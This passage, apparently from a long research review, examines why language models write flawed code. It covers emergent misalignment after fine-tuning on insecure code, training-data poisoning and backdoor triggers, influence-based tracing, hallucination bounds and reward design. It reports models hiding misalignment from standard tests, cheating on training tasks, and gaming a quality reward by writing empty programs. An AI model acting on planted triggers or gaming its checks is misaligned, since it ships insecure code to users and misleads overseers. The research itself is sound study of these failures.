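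They compared the result with three other kinds of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Harmful answers on many subjects |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model obeys harmful requests more often, but shows no similar effect |

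The teaching example is the most informative because it uses the same insecure code. If flawed code were enough to cause the change, both models should have become misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the answer implies. Supplying insecure code for a lesson is helpful, but secretly adding a vulnerability to code that another person will rely on is bad behaviour. In the earlier equation, *k* could represent a kind of author, with fine-tuning making the malicious kind more likely in every context.

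The hitman answer can't be a memorised coding defect, so it is good evidence that models link insecure code to wider patterns of behaviour. But it is weaker evidence about where ordinary vulnerabilities come from. The researchers trained GPT-4o directly to write insecure code, using thousands of insecure examples and no secure ones. According to a later study that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the broad effect. The share in a public corpus is far lower. Most vulnerabilities in public code are also accidental, so they suggest a careless author more than a malicious one.

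Context affects this tendency too. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string, every model fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had given none before. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee remarks that the effect does not appear with in-context learning, where the examples are given in the prompt without fine-tuning. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that one vulnerable function in a prompt has little effect.

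### Replications and criticisms

Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. It appears in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) adds cases of models becoming misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Insecure code is therefore one of many triggers and may not be special.

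Attempts to fix the problem can hide it without removing it. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested common remedies, such as diluting the insecure data with good examples or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. The models passed general tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the original training data. For code, this means a model could look safe on a standard benchmark and still write flawed programs when a prompt resembles the flawed code it was trained on.

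*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a different explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". On this view, the model loses some of the training that kept it polite rather than acquiring a malicious character. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pre-trained and so had no safety training to lose. This version answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a web application and judge the text that the model put there. They warn that insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in this test. For example, a web page that pops up the message "join my cult" is both.

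The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main rates come from eight questions that the researchers selected, and another language model judged the answers. Fewer than a tenth of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's answers were misaligned, compared with 20% of GPT-4o's. Most of the fine-tuning datasets are at least partly synthetic. When one team fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers written by people, it became broadly misaligned, but much of its output was incoherent, so the model may have been partly broken rather than malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that separates different kinds of misalignment instead of combining them in one score.

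### Looking for the tendency inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correlate with a particular property of the text. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes.

Betley and colleagues describe a study which found that fine-tuning on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* describes another, which found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had changed in nearly the same direction. The group that ran this second study later argued that training produces a broad change rather than a narrow one because the broad change is easier to learn.

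The tendency seems to exist before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

Steering can partly reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two versions of steering towards honesty, both using a direction found in the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, so the model's internal representation of honesty had survived.

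These studies measured models' answers to questions rather than the security of their programs, and a feature for malicious advice may be unrelated to a forgotten input check. To test whether a similar feature underlies ordinary flaws, researchers could compare a model's activations on vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and find the direction that best separates the two. They would then steer the model towards and away from vulnerable code while it wrote new programs, attack those programs, and repeat the test with random directions of the same size. If steering towards vulnerable code also produced more wrong operators and off-by-one errors, the model would appear to have a general tendency to write bad code. If it produced only the kinds of vulnerability used to find the direction, the model would more likely have learned many separate habits.

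## Can a flawed output be traced to the training data that caused it?

Tracing starts from a single flawed output and looks for the training examples that contributed to it, whereas the cleaning experiments changed thousands of training examples and counted flaws across thousands of outputs. A researcher can search the corpus for similar text or test whether a suspected text was in the corpus. A third method, the only one of the three that directly addresses causation, is to estimate how the output would change if the model had trained without a particular example.

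### Searching for the same code

The Bloom filter that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used shows whether a corpus contains a passage, but not which file it came from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridSourceTracker, a tool that finds the files. A small language model turns each file into a list of numbers, with similar code getting similar lists. A database then returns the 100 files closest to the query, and the tool ranks them by comparing short fingerprints of their text, a method that universities use to catch plagiarism.

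In the main test, the tool had to find the source of a code fragment among 100,000 candidates from The Stack v2. Half of the fragments had gone through a step that randomly replaced some of their names. The score is 100% if the right file always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. The researchers also tested OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches:

| Fragment length | Average lines of code | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
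|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 68.9% | 39.2% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 95.4% | 53.4% |

OLMoTrace apparently received only fragments that had gone through the renaming step, which probably exaggerates the gap. But exact matching is still weak on renamed code, because each changed name splits the fragment into shorter pieces that many files share.

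A typical buggy line is around 25 tokens long, which is often too short for either tool to trace, and a full training corpus has hundreds of millions of files that could be mistaken for its source. Every test fragment also had a true source. When a model writes code that has none, the search will still return the nearest matches. Gurioli and colleagues state that their tool does not establish that a similarity results from memorisation.

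### When the corpus is closed

Outsiders can't search the training data when developers keep it closed. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary can't be searched for a particular piece of code.

A membership test is used to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training corpus. One common sign is low perplexity, meaning the model gives the text's tokens high probabilities. But predictable code has low perplexity whether or not the model has seen it. Counterfactual memorisation accounts for this by comparing models trained with and without the text, but for a closed model there is usually no suitable second model.

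A membership test can also only check a text that the researcher already has. Even a correct result shows only whether the model trained on that text. The model may have trained on a buggy file but learned the bug from somewhere else.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate without retraining how a trained model would change if one example were added to or removed from its training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

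Let *f* be the log-probability that the model gives to an output, *N* the number of training examples, and *L<sub>m</sub>* the loss on example *m*. Adding one copy of *m* changes *f* by approximately

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L_m$$

The formula combines three things:

- ∇*L<sub>m</sub>* describes how the example pushes on each of the model's parameters.
- *H*<sup>−1</sup> adjusts that push for the rest of the training data, which holds some combinations of parameters firmly in place and leaves others free to move.
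- ∇*f* describes how much the resulting movement changes the probability of the output.

Removing the example has the opposite effect.

In the age-check example, 800 of the 10,000 checks are wrong, and the formula gives +0.00115 for each wrong check and −0.0001 for each correct one. It correctly predicts that adding one wrong check raises the error rate from 8% to about 8.01%. But the formula assumes that the change is small. Adding up its estimates for removing all 800 wrong checks gives an error rate of 3.2%, when the true rate would be zero.

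A further problem with large neural networks is that the classical derivation assumes training has reached a single best set of parameters. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many different sets would do about equally well. Grosse and colleagues explain that the formula, slightly modified, then estimates only how the finished model would change if it adjusted to the example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to their current values. They expect this to miss larger changes during training, such as a model reorganising how it represents something.

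When the researchers applied the method, mostly to answers in ordinary English, they rarely found a training text with an influence above 0.1, which corresponds to making the answer about 10% more likely. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many texts together. Influence was still uneven, and in a 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. But the researchers scanned millions of texts, so even the top 1% is tens of thousands of them.

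### The text that states a fact may not be the one that matters

Keyword search and influence methods can identify different training passages. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. For about 5,400 facts, they retrieved passages with keyword search and with an influence method called TrackStar. They then trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

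Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. But training on the passages it found raised the probability of the answer by an average of only 0.83 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar's. Many of TrackStar's passages did not state the fact and only made the model more likely to produce a certain name or type of answer.

The researchers also traced 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. Only 7.1% of the influential passages supported the wrong answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. Passages that mentioned part of the question or answer were far more common, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information.

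Bugs could work the same way. In the earlier loop example, a search for loops that use `i < n` by mistake would find 100 of them, but about 99% of the influence would come from the 9,800 loops that use it correctly.

### How faithful are the estimates?

The only sure way to check an influence estimate is to retrain the model without the example. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this check on methods that follow a model through its training instead of looking only at the finished version. They left an example out of one training step, continued training as before, and compared the actual change with the estimated one.

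For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects was only 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training updates). The largest error arose because the standard method assumes a simple form of training, but the model was trained with AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Correcting this raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67. For GPT-2, the correlation rose from between 0.37 and 0.48 to between 0.73 and 0.84.

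The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training that followed the example. The estimates may therefore be less accurate for pre-training, where trillions of tokens may follow a flawed file. The method also estimates the effect of skipping an example once, and that effect may be tiny if the training data contains other copies.

Computing time is another difficulty. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (*Influcoder*, 2026) ran several tracing methods on 10,000 chat examples, using a model with 1 billion parameters. Even the fastest method that calculated each example's effect on the parameters took about 23 minutes. At that speed, the 87 million files in the cleaned edition of The Stack v2 would take roughly 140 days on the same equipment. Kachler and colleagues trained a small model that predicts the results much faster, but its accuracy drops significantly on unfamiliar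 kinds of data.

Their tests also raise doubts about the *H*<sup>−1</sup> term, which is far too large to calculate exactly. One method that estimates it scored 0.15 at finding toxic examples (1 is perfect), while a simpler method that ignores it scored 0.63.

### Using influence to detect insecure output

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, used part of the same formula for a different purpose. Their method, CodeSIFT, has a model answer a batch of prompts and estimates how far the model's parameters would have to move to learn each answer. If the average estimate is significantly higher than for a set of harmless prompts, CodeSIFT flags the batch.

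The researchers wrote 400 prompts that lead models to produce insecure Python and 400 ordinary ones, and tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For prompts about logins and sessions, AUROC was 0.6 to 0.85 at the lowest level of contamination and close to 1 once 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. For prompts about networks and cloud services, it peaked at 0.88 to 0.98. The false alarm rate matched the level the researchers had set.

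CodeSIFT can't identify which prompt in a batch is bad, and it doesn't trace outputs to training files. The malicious and ordinary prompts were also for different programs, so a high score may partly reflect an unusual task. Comparing secure and insecure answers to the same prompt would show whether it does.

The method relies on insecure answers being unlike most of what the model learned. A flaw that is common in public code might resemble what the model learned and get a low score.

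### Planted flaws have a known cause

Tracing methods are hard to check on ordinary bugs because nobody knows which training examples caused them. Researchers therefore plant flawed examples in the training data. If the model then produces the planted flaw, they know where it came from. Cotroneo and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showed that planted flaws do reach the output.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, used planted flaws to test a method called CodeTracer. They fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 clean Python files and, for most types of attack, 20 planted ones. The planted files taught the model to write insecure code when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one such output, CodeTracer works as follows:

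1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in a way that ignores details such as variable names.
2. A search finds the 500 training files with the most similar code.
3. The language model judges whether each of them behaves in the same unsafe way.

CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files across eight types of attack and three vulnerabilities. Ten other methods missed between 17% and 100%, although several of them were designed for other problems, such as finding which document in a prompt misled a model. After the files that CodeTracer flagged were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, so those files included the cause.

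False alarms are a bigger problem than the reported rate suggests. In one case, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate that rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 planted files to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged had not been planted. Some of these may have contained the same unsafe code naturally.

CodeTracer looks for files that share the flaw, and in this experiment those files nearly always caused the flawed output. This approach is limited when a vulnerability is common, because thousands of files might share it, the search would keep only 500, and the language model could not identify which of them had influenced the output. Gao and colleagues also assume that users report bad outputs honestly.

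### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted data an attack needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text that contained a small number of planted documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

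The model learned a general rule, to write nonsense after the trigger. The gibberish was different in each document, so there was no single passage to memorise. The strong effect of so few documents therefore does not support the memorisation pathway. In a second experiment, the model learned to switch from English to German.

The frequencies explain why the size of the corpus mattered so little. The trigger appeared only in the planted documents, so gibberish followed it 100% of the time, however much clean text surrounded them. An ordinary bug has to compete with correct code in the same context. The effect of adding 250 wrong examples is therefore very different:

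| | Smaller corpus | Corpus 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gibberish after the trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Age checks before planting | 800 wrong out of 10,000 (8%) | 16,000 wrong out of 200,000 (8%) |
| Wrong age checks after adding 250 more | 10.2% | 8.1% |

A rare trigger resembles some natural cases. If almost all the public code for an obscure library comes from a few hundred copies of a bad tutorial, those copies could determine what a model writes for that library. Common tasks such as checking an age or querying a database are different, because no small group of files supplies most of the examples.

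The result may not apply to code, since the models produced only text. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the attacks as simple and their effects as low-stakes. Further training on clean data also weakened the language switch, and commercial models go through a lot of later training.

### A few texts or thousands

The two pathways should leave different traces. For the examples used so far, the positive influence would come from:

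| | A memorised file | A common mistake | A usual line in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the influence | 200 copies of one text | 800 unrelated programs | 9,800 correct loops and 100 wrong ones |
| Share held by the largest source, counting copies as one | Nearly all | About 0.1% | About 0.01% |

Copies of a file have to count as one source, as they do in a deletion test. Otherwise, a list that scores each copy separately could make one memorised file look like a widespread habit.

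The researcher also has to separate the flaw from the rest of the output. Many files make a line such as `return age > 18` more likely simply because the model learns Python from them. Measuring influence on the difference between the log-probabilities of the buggy line and the corrected one would cancel most of this general effect.

There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for bugs or vulnerabilities that occur naturally in training data. The closest is *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), in which Xing, Xie and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code. They then trained the model for one step on each of 20,000 files it had not seen, and measured whether each step made it better or worse at predicting correct solutions to programming problems.

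Most files had almost no effect. Python files varied more than files in other languages in their effect on basic Python problems, so some helped or harmed noticeably. This suggests that influence is spread across many files, but Xing and colleagues measured how useful each file was, not whether the model learned a flaw from it. They also averaged over as many as 200 solutions, which would hide a file that strongly affected only one.

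The effects also changed during training. The rank correlation between files' effects after 20 billion and 100 billion tokens was only 0.26, compared with 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion. If the influence of flawed files shifts in the same way, a trace from the finished model could miss a file from which the model learned a bug early in training.

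## Would a model trained only on correct code still write flawed code?

Even a model trained only on correct code would make mistakes, and these could not come from copied defects or common bad habits in its training data. Some flaws in generated code may therefore have no source in the training data to trace them to.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The paper's examples are false statements in ordinary text, such as invented birthdays, but the theorem applies to any kind of error.

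### Errors from error-free data

The argument links writing a valid answer to recognising one. A model gives every possible answer a probability, so it can also act as a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if its probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that would be a poor classifier must also write errors:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

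- err is the probability that the model's answer is wrong.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is how often the classifier is wrong on a test in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors. It accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|.
- |*V*| is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |*E*| is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones.
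- *δ* measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own answers that are above the threshold and the share of correct answers that are. Pre-training pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose a library controls 1,000 machines, and each needs a mode number from 0 to 99 that follows no pattern, as in `start("pump_7", mode=37)`. The corpus has correct calls for 800 machines and none for the other 200. A model can learn the 800 numbers, but for each of the other machines, the best it can do is give every number a 1% probability.

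The threshold is 1/99, slightly more than 1%, so the classifier rejects the correct number for all 200 machines. That is 20% of the valid half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 10%. Each prompt has one valid answer and 99 wrong ones, and *δ* is zero because 80% of answers are above the threshold in both cases. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% − 1% = 19%. The model's actual error rate is 19.8%, since it guesses for 20% of the machines and 99% of those guesses are wrong.

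The bound holds because a model's probabilities must add up to 1. If a calibrated model assigns low probability to the valid answers for 20% of prompts, about 20% of its output must consist of low-probability answers. Few of those can be valid, because wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. Lowering the temperature helps with a minority flaw, but it would not help here because the model has no better answer to switch to.

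These errors come from a gap in the corpus, since adding calls for the missing 200 machines would remove them. Cleaning the corpus could not remove them, because every file is already correct. Adding more code also has a limit, since no public corpus can cover every private library.

### Which coding mistakes does this explain?

The argument covers mistakes about details that follow no pattern and about patterns the model can't represent. It doesn't explain the age check, because if all 10,000 checks in the corpus were correct, the rule would be easy to learn and the model should almost always write `>=`.

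The loop example shows the effect of a model that can't represent the pattern. After someone corrects every loop, `i < n` is right in 9,800 of them and `i <= n` in the other 200. For questions with exactly one correct answer out of *C* choices, a related theorem needs no calibration term:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest classification error that any model of that type could achieve. If the model can't tell the unusual loops from the rest, opt is 2%, and with two choices the error rate is at least 2%. Greedy decoding gives exactly 2%, and sampling at temperature 1 gives 3.9%.

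For details that follow no pattern, another result shows that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. A large share suggests that many other facts are missing from the corpus altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. In code, the closest equivalents are probably option names and default values in rarely used libraries.

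### Objections and limits

The theorem assumes a calibrated model, which describes pre-trained models better than finished ones. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable. A coding agent can also look up the mode numbers in the library's manual.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of an error very small. This is compatible with the bound. If the corpus covered 999 of the 1,000 machines, the error rate would be about 0.1%. *Innovation* (2026) criticises the bound in an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), because it becomes uninformative for a large enough corpus without an added assumption about how regular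 the facts are.

The theorem also defines an error by the prompt and the answer alone. A program that is wrong because of something in another file doesn't fit this definition. The argument therefore shows that correct training data may not be enough, but we can't use it to estimate how many coding errors would remain.

### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Mistakes that people rarely make are another possible sign of causes outside the data. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, examined 333 faulty Python functions by three early models: CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. They found ten patterns. Over a third of the functions showed more than one, so the percentages are shares of all the labels:

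| Pattern | What goes wrong | All three models | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does a different task from the one requested | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Missing corner case | The code fails only in unusual cases | 15.3% | 23.5% |
| Hallucinated object | The code uses a function or object that nothing defines | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete generation | The function is empty or stops partway | 9.6% | 9.8% |
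| Silly mistake | The code has a pointless step, such as an `if` with two identical branches | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Wrong attribute | The code uses a property that the object doesn't have | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Unrequested step | The code does something extra that breaks it | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Prompt-biased code | The code works only for the example in the prompt | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Syntax error | The code breaks the rules of the language | 6.1% | 3.3% |
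| Wrong input type | The code passes the wrong kind of value | 5.9% | 2.6% |

In a survey of 34 programmers and researchers, respondents rated misinterpretations and missing corner cases, which make up 36% of the labels, as the most similar to human mistakes. Tambon and colleagues consider five other patterns, which make up 45% of the labels, unusual for people: undefined objects, unfinished functions, silly mistakes, wrong attributes and unrequested steps. In one example of an unrequested step, Codex had to list a program's command-line flags and also sorted them alphabetically.

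The 45% is only a rough guide, because the researchers didn't count human bugs on the same tasks. Findings from other comparisons differ on how similar model and human mistakes are. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Codex's code shared common mistakes with human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that interface problems made up over 250,000 of the 429,247 defects in its human-written Python, while the most common defects in code from three newer models were substantially different.

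The types of mistake have also changed. *CodeTD* (2026) reports that about 78% of incorrect programs from modern code models have logic errors, and that syntax errors are rare. In Gao and colleagues' December 2025 survey, since extended to 126 studies, the most common bugs are functional ones and those that affect stability, and a substantial proportion are attributed to hallucination. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) classes an error as a hallucination if even a perfect debugger couldn't fix the code without replacing something it relies on, such as a module that doesn't exist. An off-by-one error is an ordinary error under this definition.

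### What a resemblance can prove

A mistake that looks human may not come from human code. In one of Tambon and colleagues' examples, Codex wrote a function to check whether an address refers to the user's own computer, but missed some of the possible names. A survey respondent admitted they would forget a case like this too. The request doesn't list every case, so a person and a model can miss the same one independently.

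An unfamiliar mistake could still come from the training data. In another example, Codex called `find_path_to_glob`, a function that isn't defined anywhere. Public code often calls functions that are defined in other files, so a model could learn from sound projects to call a helper function without defining it.

Published code is also a poor record of the mistakes people make. Programmers often leave functions half-written, but they usually finish them before sharing the file. Unfinished functions should therefore be rarer in a corpus than in everyday programming, which makes copying a less likely explanation when a model writes one. When a model misinterprets a request, its code may be entirely correct for some other task, so there may be no flawed original to find.

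A resemblance can suggest which training examples to test, but it can't show that they caused the mistake.

### Unclear requests and missing context

A flawed task description can also lead to flawed code. One task in Tambon and colleagues' test set had a description that didn't match what its tests checked. Each model still wrote at least one program that passed, but all the faulty answers to it in their sample were misinterpretations. In another task, a misplaced line break made the description ambiguous, and up to 72% of the bug labels were for missing corner cases.

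Tambon and colleagues left out tasks that depended on other code in the same project, because even a programmer would struggle without seeing that code. They still found programs written for the wrong version of Python when the prompt had not specified a version. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) similarly describes models guessing missing details and then failing the tests. According to *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a model working in a large project can also misunderstand how the software is built or break a rule that the code never states.

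### Errors that build up

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* classifies each bug by the first piece of wrong code, because a model's earlier output affects what it writes next. Small risks also add up. If each line of a 200-line program had an independent 0.5% chance of containing a mistake, about 63% of such programs would have at least one.

However, writing one token at a time doesn't cause errors by itself. If every token probability were exactly right, sampling tokens in sequence would produce whole programs with the right frequencies. Errors build up because the probabilities are slightly wrong, and one bad token can lead to code unlike anything the model learned from. Kalai and colleagues likewise attribute errors mainly to fitting the distribution of text, though they accept that a model's design can add more. Coding agents can also run a program and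 repair early mistakes.

### Rewards that encourage flaws

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate its corpus, but in reinforcement learning, a checker scores the programs the model writes, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. If the checker only runs tests, a vulnerable program that passes gets the same reward as a safe one.

Pass-or-fail scoring also encourages guessing. If a model doesn't know a machine's mode number, a guess has a 1% chance of passing, while leaving it blank has none. Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of caution by having GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. Based on calculations from their scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A ranking based only on correct answers would favour the less reliable version.

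Rewards may also affect style. Kadam cites research on ordinary text in which models trained on human preferences earned higher rewards largely by writing longer answers. The same effect could make generated code wordier, but those studies didn't measure code quality.

### Rewarding secure and maintainable code

The obvious remedy is to reward quality as well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, did this with a method called REAL. For security, their static analyser checks whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without a safeguard. For maintainability, they use MyPy, a tool that finds missing or inconsistent data types. The reward is

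$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}}$$

where *r*<sub>quality</sub> is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, *r*<sub>function</sub> is the share of tests passed, and *α* sets the balance. A program that can't run gets −1.

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone. The model learned to write empty programs or just comments, which contain nothing for the analyser to flag. Assuming that an empty program counts as runnable, the rewards would be:

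| Program | Tests only | Quality only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Works but is insecure | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Works and has no flagged flaws | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the combined reward favours the third program over both of the others.

Yao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On database tasks, REAL produced more code that both worked and was secure than any other method they tried, at every size. On a broader set of security tasks, REAL did best for the two larger models, but ordinary fine-tuning on safe solutions did slightly better for the smallest. As in the cleaning experiments, though, the training and the evaluation used the same kind of analyser.

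Kadam's tests suggest that this problem is common. He compared methods for improving code with a simple alternative, best-of-*n*, which generates several programs and keeps the one that ranks highest. Given the same number of attempts, methods that trained the model or fed an analyser's warnings back to it clearly beat best-of-*n* only on the warnings their own analysers counted. Of 66 prominent methods, 51 appeared to improve on a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-*n* on its main goal. Security methods reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

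### How firmly does the corpus fix the output?

The empty programs show that later training can move a model's output far from the frequencies in its pre-training corpus. But reinforcement learning can only reward programs that the model sometimes writes, so pre-training still affects which improvements are possible.

Best-of-*n* sampling, which generates several programs and keeps the highest-ranked one, can greatly improve results without further training. If a model writes secure, working code in 25% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will succeed about 90% of the time. Real gains are smaller because a model may fail the same task repeatedly and the ranking may pick the wrong program.

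These points probably apply to current models, though the evidence is less direct. REAL used small models, and Tambon and colleagues' models are now very old. Among thirteen current models, Kadam found that security and maintainability improved with general ability, while efficiency did not. He did not separate the effects of cleaner data, better rewards and greater skill. To separate these effects, researchers could train some copies of one pre-trained model with tests alone and others with tests and simulated attacks. They could then repeat this with a model pre-trained on cleaned code, and try new attacks on the programs that all the models write.
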